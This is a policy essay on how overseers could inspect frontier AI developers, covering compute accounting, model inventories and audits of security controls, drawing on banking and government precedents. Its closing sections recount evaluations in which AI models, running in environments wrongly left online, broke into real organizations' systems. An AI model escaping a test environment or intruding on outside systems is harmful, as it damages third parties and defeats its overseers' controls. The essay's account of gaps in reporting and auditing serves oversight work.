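Discretion has a drawback if the result depends on who exercises it. This effect is hard to measure because different examiners usually see different firms. A 1994 US law provided a way to measure it by making state and federal examiners take turns at state-chartered banks, generally every 12 or 18 months. A bank's condition may change between visits, but over many banks and years, both groups should find the banks in similar condition on average.

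*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare ratings of the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap appeared in every component of the rating and was largest for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgment. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, an early version of the study covered 15 years of examinations of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

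States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners had higher rates of bank failure. Banks with a wider gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to fail later. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that lenient examiners delayed needed corrections. Weak local economies could explain part of the link, since state examiners were also more lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when more banks fail. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* is more cautious than the 2013 draft and says only that the inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

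Concern for the local economy and a shortage of money and skilled staff helped explain why state examiners were lenient. The study found no evidence that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. A waiting period before an examiner can join a supervised firm would not address the concern for the local economy or the shortages.

Some of the figures banks reported also changed as a federal examination approached, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as window-dressing for the stricter examiner. Alternation may also blur responsibility. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research links it to the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic Bank, arguing that regulators acted too late and blamed each other. This argument rests on two cases and is much weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings.

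### What should carry over to AI developers

The Portuguese result probably applies to AI developers, because it depends on an incentive that they share. Banks value their own loans and gain from valuing them generously, just as developers assess their own models' risks and gain from finding them low. An inspector who can read the original test results and question the people who ran the tests should be able to find some of the understated risks. There may be more to find than at a bank, since developers have no equivalent of long-established accounting standards. But AI inspectors would also know less than bank examiners, who can learn from a record of past defaults. Even with a mature technology, inspectors can overlook a serious danger, as they did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio.

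Findings about AI developers will also go out of date, but bank data can't show how fast. A developer can start using a new model internally overnight, and a finding about the old model's safeguards may no longer apply the next morning. A finding about who can enter the server rooms might hold for years. It therefore makes sense to schedule some inspections around events, such as the first internal use of a new model, as well as by the calendar. The FRONTIER Act's six-month limit between IVO reports isn't necessarily right for AI just because bank ratings fell behind Cole and Gunther's model at about that age.

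Cole and Gunther's result in favour of standard reports is the hardest to apply to AI. They say a model like theirs typically needs 50 to 100 failures to make accurate forecasts. Enough US banks failed in the late 1980s, but only 11 failed in 1994. An overseer of AI developers has no series of catastrophes from which to learn how worrying a missing security control or a tenfold increase in training compute is. It could use lesser incidents instead, but the number found would depend partly on how hard each developer looks for them.

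The timeliness of reports should still carry over. An overseer may not know how to weigh every answer on a quarterly form, but it can use the form to notice when an inspection is out of date. For example, an inspector might have approved the safeguards on an unreleased model when only one team used it. If the latest form shows that most of the company now uses the model, she has a reason to go back.

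Targeting would work differently with five developers, because an overseer can visit them all and only has to choose where to look inside each one. If a developer runs 400 internal projects and the inspector has time for 20, the Gujarat results suggest that she should choose most of them herself. But new AI inspectors would have little experience to guide those choices. If they drew a few of the 20 at random, they could check whether they find more problems in the projects they chose themselves than in the random ones.

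Inconsistency between inspectors is likely to be as common in AI as in banking and much harder to detect. Agarwal and colleagues could average over many banks, but there are few AI developers. If one team gives developer A a 2 and another gives developer B a 3, nobody can tell whether the companies differ or the teams do. The small number of developers does make it practical for an overseer to have two teams examine the same company and write down their conclusions before comparing them. The overseer would also have to watch who picks the inspector. Banks can choose their regulator by choosing a state or federal charter, so Agarwal and colleagues needed the legally required rotation to make a fair comparison. Developers could likewise look for a lenient IVO unless a public authority assigns the IVOs.

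## Can training compute and model lists be reported on standard forms?

Before developers can report training compute and model lists on a standard form, the overseer has to decide which operations to include in the compute total and what makes two models different. This is true even though these look like the easiest indicators to put on a form, since one is a number and the other is a count. Either decision can determine whether a developer has to comply with a law.

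### How to estimate training compute

For a common type of language model, one multiplication gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (individual weights), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) processed in training. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

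Suppose a developer trains a model with 10¹² parameters on 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by 6 gives 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. This is just under the 10²⁶ threshold in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked, and this takes a tenth as much compute as the first run. The bill counts reinforcement learning toward the total, which rises to 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would cover this developer.

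Even in this small example, the developer has to choose what compute to count. During reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The developer then trains on some of them, which takes about six. If it trains on one attempt in six, the training steps use only a third of the compute. The bill's definition does not mention the attempts, and a developer that counted only the training steps would report 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay under the threshold.

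The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula, with P in place of N, and explain why the Commission prefers compute to a parameter count. In their examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while one with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developer trained it on about 11 times as many tokens.

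The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth, the first run would take about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an employee who entered the full parameter count would overstate the compute tenfold. A form therefore needs to include the calculation method as well as the result.

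Developers can also calculate training compute from hardware use. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved (utilization). The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilization, the result is about 10²³ FLOP. This method suits an auditor because the company needs records of chip time for other purposes, such as paying its bills. The utilization figure is the weak point, because a company that enters 35% instead of 50% lowers its reported compute by 30%.

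The Commission accepts any method whose result is, in the developer's best judgment, within 30% of the true figure. When developers notify the Commission that a model meets the threshold, they have to report compute to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. A 30% margin is generous for a number that triggers legal duties. A reported 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could mean anything from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶, a margin three times as large as the reinforcement learning compute that took the example over its threshold. This example is far above the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, which is only 10²⁵ FLOP. The margin matters little in such cases, but someone has to check the calculation when a model is close to a threshold.

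### What should the total include?

Developers use much more compute than the final training run requires. They train versions that they later abandon, use one model to write training data for another, and repeat calculations to save memory. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that several of these activities be left out of the reported total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that such exclusions create loopholes. The Commission's guidelines take a position between the two.

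| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Training versions that the developer discards | Leave out | Leave out if only people learned from them | Count |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the final model (distillation) | No specific rule | Leave out | Count |
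| Generating private training data | No specific rule | Count, including discarded data | Count |
| Making open data or models that others give away | No specific rule | Leave out public synthetic data | Leave out |
| Work that only reduces risk | No specific rule | Leave out purely diagnostic tests | Leave out, with a justification |

Suppose a developer's final training run takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeated calculations add 1 × 10²⁵, discarded versions 2 × 10²⁵, a teacher model 4 × 10²⁵ and private training data 1 × 10²⁵. Under the Forum's rules, the total is 6 × 10²⁵, or 7 × 10²⁵ if the developer chooses to count the data. Under the Commission's rules, it is also 7 × 10²⁵. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, it is 1.4 × 10²⁶. The same computation is therefore 30% to 40% below a 10²⁶ threshold or 40% above it, depending on the counting rules.

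The Forum has the better argument about repeated calculations. A developer short of memory recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them, which doesn't make the model more capable. Counting this work would make a model look riskier because its developer had less memory. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that the hardware did perform these operations and that every exemption gives developers another way to hide compute. Their objection is about auditing, since total chip time is easier to verify than chip time minus whatever the company says was repetition.

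Casper and colleagues are more convincing on distillation, because a teacher model's abilities pass to its student. Discarded versions are harder to classify. The Forum reasons that they contribute nothing explicit to the final model, but a developer that trains ten versions and keeps the best one has used all ten to get it. If everything is counted, though, and one teacher has 20 students, each student's total includes all of the teacher's compute, so an official who adds up the industry's totals counts that compute 20 times.

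Casper and colleagues would not count compute used for activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to cut them. They would also leave out free resources made by others, though they suggest regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, continue training it the next day, and report only the compute used after release.

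A form with a separate line for each component can avoid much of this dispute. Casper and colleagues propose an itemized, auditable report of this kind, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. Officials could then calculate the total under any of the three sets of rules. A legal threshold still needs one official total, but if the overseer later changes its rule on distillation, it won't have to ask every company to reconstruct old records.

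### Does compute still indicate risk?

Even if an overseer settled every counting rule, the reported figure could still be a poor measure of danger, partly because a model can be distilled from a more powerful one. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, the more powerful model from which V3 learned. A compute figure with the same exclusion would be just as misleading, and the Commission's rules allow that exclusion.

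A model can also do better on a difficult task if it works on the task for longer, which takes more inference compute (the compute used to run a trained model). Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 10¹² parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write 100,000. The answer may be much better with the longer reasoning, but the model's training compute is the same whichever the customer chooses.

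Better training methods weaken the indicator more gradually. If they halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a fixed 10²⁶ line would miss it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes the 10²⁶ line but calls compute an imperfect proxy for this reason. It recommends that regulators review the line on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. The blueprint gives no rate for the decline, and DeepSeek-V3 is a single case, so it is clearer that a fixed line becomes less useful over time than how quickly it does.

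The FRONTIER Act would handle this badly because it requires officials to consider advances in both algorithms and hardware when they review the threshold every two years, but lets them only raise it. Cheaper chips are a good reason to raise the threshold, because they allow more companies to cross it with models that are no longer unusual. But better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it, and officials who wanted to do that would have to ask Congress to change the law.

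The EU has more discretion. The Commission can adjust its compute threshold, and it can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence. It can't argue that its safeguards make a capable model harmless. The compute figure determines who has to make an argument, and officials then decide on broader evidence.

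Compute still has the advantage that developers know it early. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Because distillation needs a capable model to learn from, a compute threshold may catch the first model with a dangerous ability and miss later ones trained with less compute. But a new training method or heavy use of inference compute could put even that first model below the threshold.

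A spending threshold can close some of the gaps. Data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while data written by a model is cheap but takes many operations. A developer can therefore shift between the two to keep either spending or compute low. Casper and colleagues suggest that a duty should apply when a developer crosses either a compute threshold or a spending threshold. ARI would cover only developers that meet both, with a spending threshold of $100 million a year on training. ARI's version excludes small firms more reliably, but a developer near the thresholds can avoid it by staying below just one of them.

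### What counts as one model?

Suppose a developer does one large training run and saves 300 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages of training. It fine-tunes the last checkpoint into 12 variants, including one for programmers and one for its safety testers that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Employees then use the same few sets of weights to run 5,000 agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. If a form asked how many models the developer has, the developer could defend answering 1, 12 or about 300, and a careless employee might count the agents and enter 5,000.

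The Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after the main training run starts as work on the same model, because techniques such as merging the weights of several models make it hard to say where one ends and another begins. But another company generally becomes responsible for a model under EU law if it modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The original developer could do the same work without adding a model to its list.

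The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law, includes a Model Documentation Form. Its fields include a model's name, release date, architecture, size, training compute and energy consumption. These are mostly hard facts that officials can compare across companies. But under the Commission's guidelines, a company has to document each model it places on the EU market and keep the documentation up to date. One form may therefore cover a dozen variants. A company's forms would also not be a full list of its models, because they would leave out any model it keeps for itself, whatever its employees use it for.

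When several variants of a foundation model each exceed a compute threshold, the Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers report only the best one every six months, since assessing all of them would be very expensive and add little. The developer could choose the best by benchmark scores or by its own overall evaluation. This saves work, but the best variant may not be the most dangerous. A version without refusals could score slightly worse on ordinary tests than a version for programmers and so never appear in a report. The proposal would allow a developer to report such a variant but not require it.

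Casper and colleagues leave the question open, but they suggest that regulators might regulate developers or whole model families instead of individual models. A company then couldn't avoid its legal duties by splitting one model into several. This approach doesn't produce a useful list, though, because an inspector who wants to examine the version without refusals first has to know that it exists.

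A workable form could have one row for each distinct set of weights that anyone uses for something other than monitoring its training, with a column for the model it came from. Agents would not get their own rows, because they are ways of using a model. The list would leave out most of the 300 checkpoints but keep all 12 variants. The company could identify each row with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, so that two clerks would agree on whether two files were the same. The form would still overcount some models, because compressing a model to run it more cheaply changes its fingerprint but may hardly change its behaviour. Officials could use the parent model column to group such copies.

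### Model inventories in banks and government

Banks have kept model inventories for years, though their models are mostly statistical methods for tasks such as predicting which borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, set out what US regulators expected. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later adopted the same guidance, under which banks should list models that are in use, in development or recently retired (FDIC, 2024). Departments could keep their own lists, but someone had to maintain one for the whole bank.

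The guidance suggested that a bank's inventory record each model's purpose, expected and actual use, restrictions, inputs, outputs, last update, responsible staff and dates of validation (an independent check that the model works). It also asked for any other models that the model depended on. A variation got its own entry, cross-referenced to related versions, if it needed a separate validation. This rule tracks risk better than counting files, because it adds entries for variants that behave differently and need a new check, but not for harmless copies. But the bank decides what needs validation, so an AI developer that applied the rule could shorten its list by deciding that its variants didn't need testing. The FDIC text partly guards against this by asking a bank's internal auditors to assess whether the inventory is accurate and complete.

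US regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes inventories as "common industry practice" and suggests only that each entry contain enough information to understand the risks. It no longer suggests listing recently retired models or specifically asks auditors to check that the inventory is complete. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), regulators also withdrew the model risk booklet from the handbook of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator.

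The new banking guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". These are the systems a frontier developer would have to list, so the guidance offers no ready-made form for them. The exclusion doesn't show that such a form is impossible. The Federal Reserve attributes the revision to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling, and does not say that inventories failed. Regulators also have reason to let each bank choose what to record, because a bank's risk depends heavily on how it uses a model. An overseer that wants to compare five AI developers has less reason to give them that choice.

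Federal agencies have tried something closer to a standard form. A 2020 executive order required them to list their uses of AI, and officials supplied a template with a few required items. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the lists in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty agencies had submitted a total of 1,241 uses, and 15 of the 20 lists had gaps or errors.

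One question asked only whether a use was planned or, if it was already running, for how long. Agencies gave no answer for 346 uses and an answer that was not on the menu for another 151, so about 60% of entries had a valid answer. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" for one system because, its officials said, none of the choices fitted and the form had no "other" option. Nine agencies listed 277 research projects that the instructions told them to leave out. Two agencies listed systems that they later decided were not AI, and the State Department removed 15 entries for this reason. Four agencies listed some uses twice.

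These were partly beginners' mistakes, and a better template would have prevented many of them. A frontier developer also knows its own models better than a large department knows every use of AI in its offices. But agencies filled in the form differently even though they had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about whether a project was planned or running. Officials designing a form for developers should first test it on several companies and include an "other" option with space for an explanation.

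GAO could find most of these errors by comparing the lists with the instructions. Missing entries are harder to find because the list doesn't contain evidence of them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the Internal Revenue Service, found 126 active AI uses in the agency's inventory as of June 2025. The public list left out 65 of these because they were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research projects. GAO, which had also interviewed officials and reviewed the agency's procedures, found that the internal list was missing some AI uses too. It recommended quality checks on existing entries and, separately, clearer internal instructions so that staff would report every use. The second recommendation suggests that some entries were missing because employees didn't know they had to report them.

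The Small Business Administration told auditors for the 2023 report that it had no uses of AI. Executive Gov reports that in 2024 Senator Joni Ernst asked the agency why it had not reported uses it had publicly acknowledged, such as detecting fraud in its loan programmes. The agency published its first inventory only in March 2026. Its officials told GAO that they could not determine why it had not published earlier ones, because records were lacking and the responsible staff had changed. For several years, an overseer who relied on the returns could not have told this agency from one that didn't use AI.

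### How the two indicators do on the five questions

| Question | Training compute | Model list |
|---|---|---|
| Can the overseer define it in advance? | Yes, with rules for each component that officials revise as methods change | Yes, once officials choose what gets a row |
| Would two people count it alike? | Roughly, if they use the same rules and disclose their methods | Only with a tested template |
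| Does it mean the same at different firms? | Less so when one firm relies on distillation and another doesn't | For rows, mostly; for the total number of models, no |
| Can an outsider recompute it? | Yes, from chip records and bills | Each entry, yes; completeness only from other records |
| Does it still track risk once firms have to report it? | Less and less, because firms can move work into exempt activities | The number of entries never did, and firms can leave models out |

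Training compute and model lists can both be reported on standard forms, but they have different uses. Compute works as a first filter, but a lower figure than last year's is not evidence of greater safety. Officials can use a model list to see what exists, choose what to examine, and notice when something new appears. The number of models has little value as a score, since a company with 40 models may be safer than one with four.

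The most serious weakness of the model list is that leaving out a model is both the easiest way to game it and the hardest to detect. If a company understates its compute, an auditor can recalculate the figure, but the auditor has no figure to check for a model the company never reported.

### What an inspector still has to check

An inspector can check whether an entry on the form is accurate by looking for the records that support it. To find omissions, she has to start with records that the company keeps for other reasons and see whether each one can be traced to an entry.

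The Commission's hardware formula can help an inspector check whether a form omits a training run. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and averages 40% of that speed. The chips could have performed about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If the training runs on the form add up to 1.9 × 10²⁶, the other 1.2 × 10²⁶ are unaccounted for, which is enough to train an unlisted model above the 10²⁶ threshold. The developer may have used them to answer customers' questions or run small experiments. The inspector can check that explanation against the logs of the largest jobs. She also needs the developer's bills from cloud providers, because a calculation based on its own chips won't include training runs on rented ones.

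Large models are also hard to store unnoticed. A model with 10¹² parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common format. An inspector could ask for a list of all sets of weights above a certain size on the company's systems and compare their fingerprints with those on the form. The inspector could also draw requests at random from the company's access logs and check that the model behind each one is on the form. A sample of 300 requests has about a 95% chance of including an unlisted model that handles 1% of requests, but it will almost certainly miss one that only a small team uses and that handles one request in 100,000.

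Some completed entries also need judgment. If a developer excludes part of its compute as safety work, someone has to read the justification and decide whether the work also made the model more capable. Someone also has to check whether two variants listed in the same row behave alike. Casper and colleagues expect disputes about such cases under any set of rules, because a company's research for one model often helps with the next.

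Interviews can reveal models that a search of the records would miss, such as one whose weights are stored on a system the inspector doesn't know about. The inspector can ask engineers on different teams which models they used last week and compare their answers with the company's list. An engineer may mention an unlisted model without knowing that the company was supposed to report it.

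## Which security controls can be checked against a list?

Once an overseer knows which models a developer holds, it needs to know how well the developer protects them. Suppose a developer reports that nobody can copy a model's weights without a second employee's approval. This could mean that the control exists, with the rule built into the software and switched on. It could mean that the control operated throughout a period, so that nobody copied the weights without approval last year. Or it could mean that the control would stop a given attacker, such as a determined thief who knew about the rule.

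An official can confirm that a security control exists by looking at a setting, and that it operated by checking records. Whether the control would stop a thief depends on what the thief tries. If the only question on a form is "Do you require two-person approval?", a yes is evidence that the control exists, but little evidence that it operated or would stop a thief.

### One day or a whole year

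Companies that handle other firms' data already pay outside auditors to examine their controls. The resulting SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports come in two types. According to Wolters Kluwer (2022), a Type 1 report describes the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually 6 to 12 months. Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* explains that for Type 1, the auditor checks how the company designed its controls and whether it put them in place. For Type 2, the auditor also draws random samples to check whether the controls worked.

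The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of employees who leave. The auditor samples them and checks the records to confirm that the company cancelled their access. A Type 1 auditor could read a good policy on departing staff but would not learn, without the sample, that three out of 25, for example, could still log in a month later.

A small sample can miss short lapses as well as rare ones. If events occur evenly over a year and an auditor checks 25 of them at random, she has about a 62% chance of picking at least one from a two-week period when the control was off. If the control was off for a single day, the chance is less than 7%.

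She also has to sample from the right records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company report of the same name, recounts Anthropic's disclosure that one safeguard had been off for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology requests did not run on traffic from the vendors that supply human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged about 133 million messages and responses with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report. Anthropic reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

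Throughout those months, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it had such filters. An auditor who sampled the filters' alerts would have missed the gap too, because the setting that turned off the filters also stopped alerts from being recorded. To find it, she would have had to sample the conversations themselves and check whether a filter had screened each one.

An audit report is also only as reliable as the auditor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) relays an allegation that fake security credentials led to a breach at a software supplier. If the allegation is true, the supplier would have passed a check that covered only whether it had a certificate.

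### Testing by people who choose their own approach

Security controls can all work as designed and still leave a gap that an attacker could use. A company might require two people to approve any copy of the weights and log every approval, while a backup system that the rule doesn't cover makes another copy each night. Both controls would pass a Type 2 audit, but a tester allowed to try any way of obtaining the weights would look for the backup.

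Security staff call this kind of authorized attack red teaming. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper from Google, argues that even a company with strong controls needs an assurance programme to make sure they work as intended. Red teaming is one of the four functions the paper describes, alongside fixing known flaws, responding to attacks and studying likely attackers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to check whether technical audits such as red teaming are "formalized". HITRUST's AI security certification requires red teaming to find out whether countermeasures work. But a company could meet a requirement to hold a test with a two-day exercise that excludes the systems that store its model weights. A better form would record who did the testing, how long it lasted, what was off limits and what the testers found.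 Someone who understands security would still have to judge whether the test was serious.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with the company's agreement, and found weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. That control matters for this kind of evidence because a company that chooses the target can steer testers away from its weakest system, even without meaning to.

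### Security levels defined by the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND, provides the most widely used scale for protecting model weights. It identifies 38 attack methods and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a company could withstand. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, describes SL1 as defence against amateurs, SL3 as defence against crime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as defence against a state that has made the company a priority target. SL2 and SL4 cover attackers in between.

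The RAND report also recommends a preliminary set of controls for each level. An official can check whether a company has those controls, but which attackers they would stop is an expert estimate. That estimate can go out of date while the list stays the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable. A company that met SL3 in 2024 and changed nothing might therefore no longer keep out a crime syndicate.

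The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the AI companies, has begun to turn the top level into detailed requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The requirements are meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Some are easy to check, such as double-door vestibules at every entrance. For others, according to the draft, nobody knows whether meeting the requirement is enough.

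| Requirement in the SL5 draft | What an official can tick off | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites | Both devices are installed and certified | Whether any long-distance link can be made safe from a leading state |
| Five tiers of staff vetting | Each person has passed the checks for her tier | Whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help |
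| Screening of outside data for hidden attacks | Data stays in isolation until software and a person have checked it | Whether any method can reliably detect a sophisticated attack |

Testing can only partly close this gap. If a lone tester breaks in within three weeks, the company clearly doesn't meet SL5. But the overseer learns little from her failure about whether the company could stop 1,000 people working for two years. They would put in about 100,000 weeks of work, more than 30,000 times as much as she did.

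In a few cases, an official can calculate part of how well a control works. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the rooms that hold the model weights. At one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, whether the thief is an amateur or a state agency, which gives the company time to notice. Compressing the weights would shorten that time, and an inspector still has to look for other exits, since a thief could carry out a disk.

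RAND has also extended its scale from weights to algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to attack and again defines five levels by the attacker. Insights are harder than weights to protect with a list because an employee can give one away in a brief conversation. The report calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes what a company would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and lets the company decide which insights deserve that protection. Two developers that claim the third level may therefore be protecting very different things, so a form would need to record what each claimed level applies to.

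### What developers already commit to

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also start by setting a security goal, which names the threats their protections should withstand, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They then adopt the protections listed in the Code or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. An official can check the listed protections one by one, but has to judge whether an alternative is as good.

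*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights, hardware security keys and limits on outgoing data. According to the report, the company designed its current protections for weights to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. The report says no frontier developer can currently keep those attackers out.

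The first sort put security on a form because a control is either in place or it isn't. That is a good reason to list the ten controls there, but the resulting score would not rank companies by how hard they are to steal from. An official could confirm that Anthropic has all ten, and by Anthropic's own account a determined state might still be able to steal from it. Another developer could have the same ten controls and a worse record of noticing intruders.

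*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers report their physical and cyber protections to the government, with requirements that could tighten as models become more capable. It adds that companies may need help from intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels of protection. Overseers would probably need the same help to judge whether a company had reached them, since few people outside those agencies know what a leading state can do.

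### When the isolation failed

In 2026, several developers discovered that their models had broken into real organizations during security tests. In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company inside a closed environment, usually without the safeguards that protect public versions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) explains that the instructions told its models they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had entered the systems of three real organizations.

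The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had been involved in a similar incident at Irregular. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular would not say at that point whether other clients were affected. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, adds that Irregular attributed disclosures by Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to the same issue and said it had told the affected developers in late July.

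Suppose Anthropic had filled in a security form for these tests at the end of June, before anyone knew.

| Question on the form | Honest answer | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tests run on machines separate from your sensitive systems? | Yes | This was true throughout |
| Do the instructions tell the model whether it has internet access? | Yes | They said it had none, which was wrong |
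| Does a specialist firm provide some of the environments? | Yes | The specialist's environments were the ones left open |
| Does anyone check that fictional targets don't match real organizations? | Yes | Irregular's check missed a real match |
| Do you review records of the tests? | Yes, a sample | The reviews had not found the incidents |
| Are the environments cut off from the internet? | Yes | They were not |
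| Has a model entered an outside system this year? | Not to our knowledge | One had done so in April |

The first five answers would have been true. The company would have answered the isolation question honestly but incorrectly, and its last answer would have been accurate only as a statement of what it knew. Nobody would have had to game the form. A signed attestation might not have helped, because the executive who signed it would have believed it.

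### A better question, and who would have asked it

A different question could have caught the problem: "When did someone last try to reach the internet from inside this environment, and what happened?" The company would have had to run the test or leave the answer blank. Such a test is also far more likely to find the problem than reading records, because the open connection was probably there in every run of an affected environment. The incidents occurred in only about one run in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

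Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also wants them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, which puts open-ended testing on the list. The company admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense" and that its earlier push to improve security had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It has added tests that imitate this failure to its pre-release checks. Lists often grow this way, and each new item protects best against a failure that has already happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, so a company that checked for an open connection beforehand could have found none.

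An inspector might have found the open connection in June if she had asked to watch a test being set up. She might equally have spent her visit on the servers that hold the weights, where most people would have expected the greatest danger. The incidents show that honest answers can be worthless, but not that an inspector would have done better.

These cases do show a use for a simple form on which each developer lists the outside firms that test its models. If every developer had to file one, an overseer could have read Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July and asked Irregular's other clients the same day whether they had the same problem. Instead, the public learned of the four companies' cases over seven weeks.

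Even the number of incidents was open to interpretation. Anthropic counted three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario, across six runs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the issue came from a single scenario and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. On a form with a field for the number of incidents, a company could have entered one, three or six. Someone with access to both companies' records could find out why their accounts differ.

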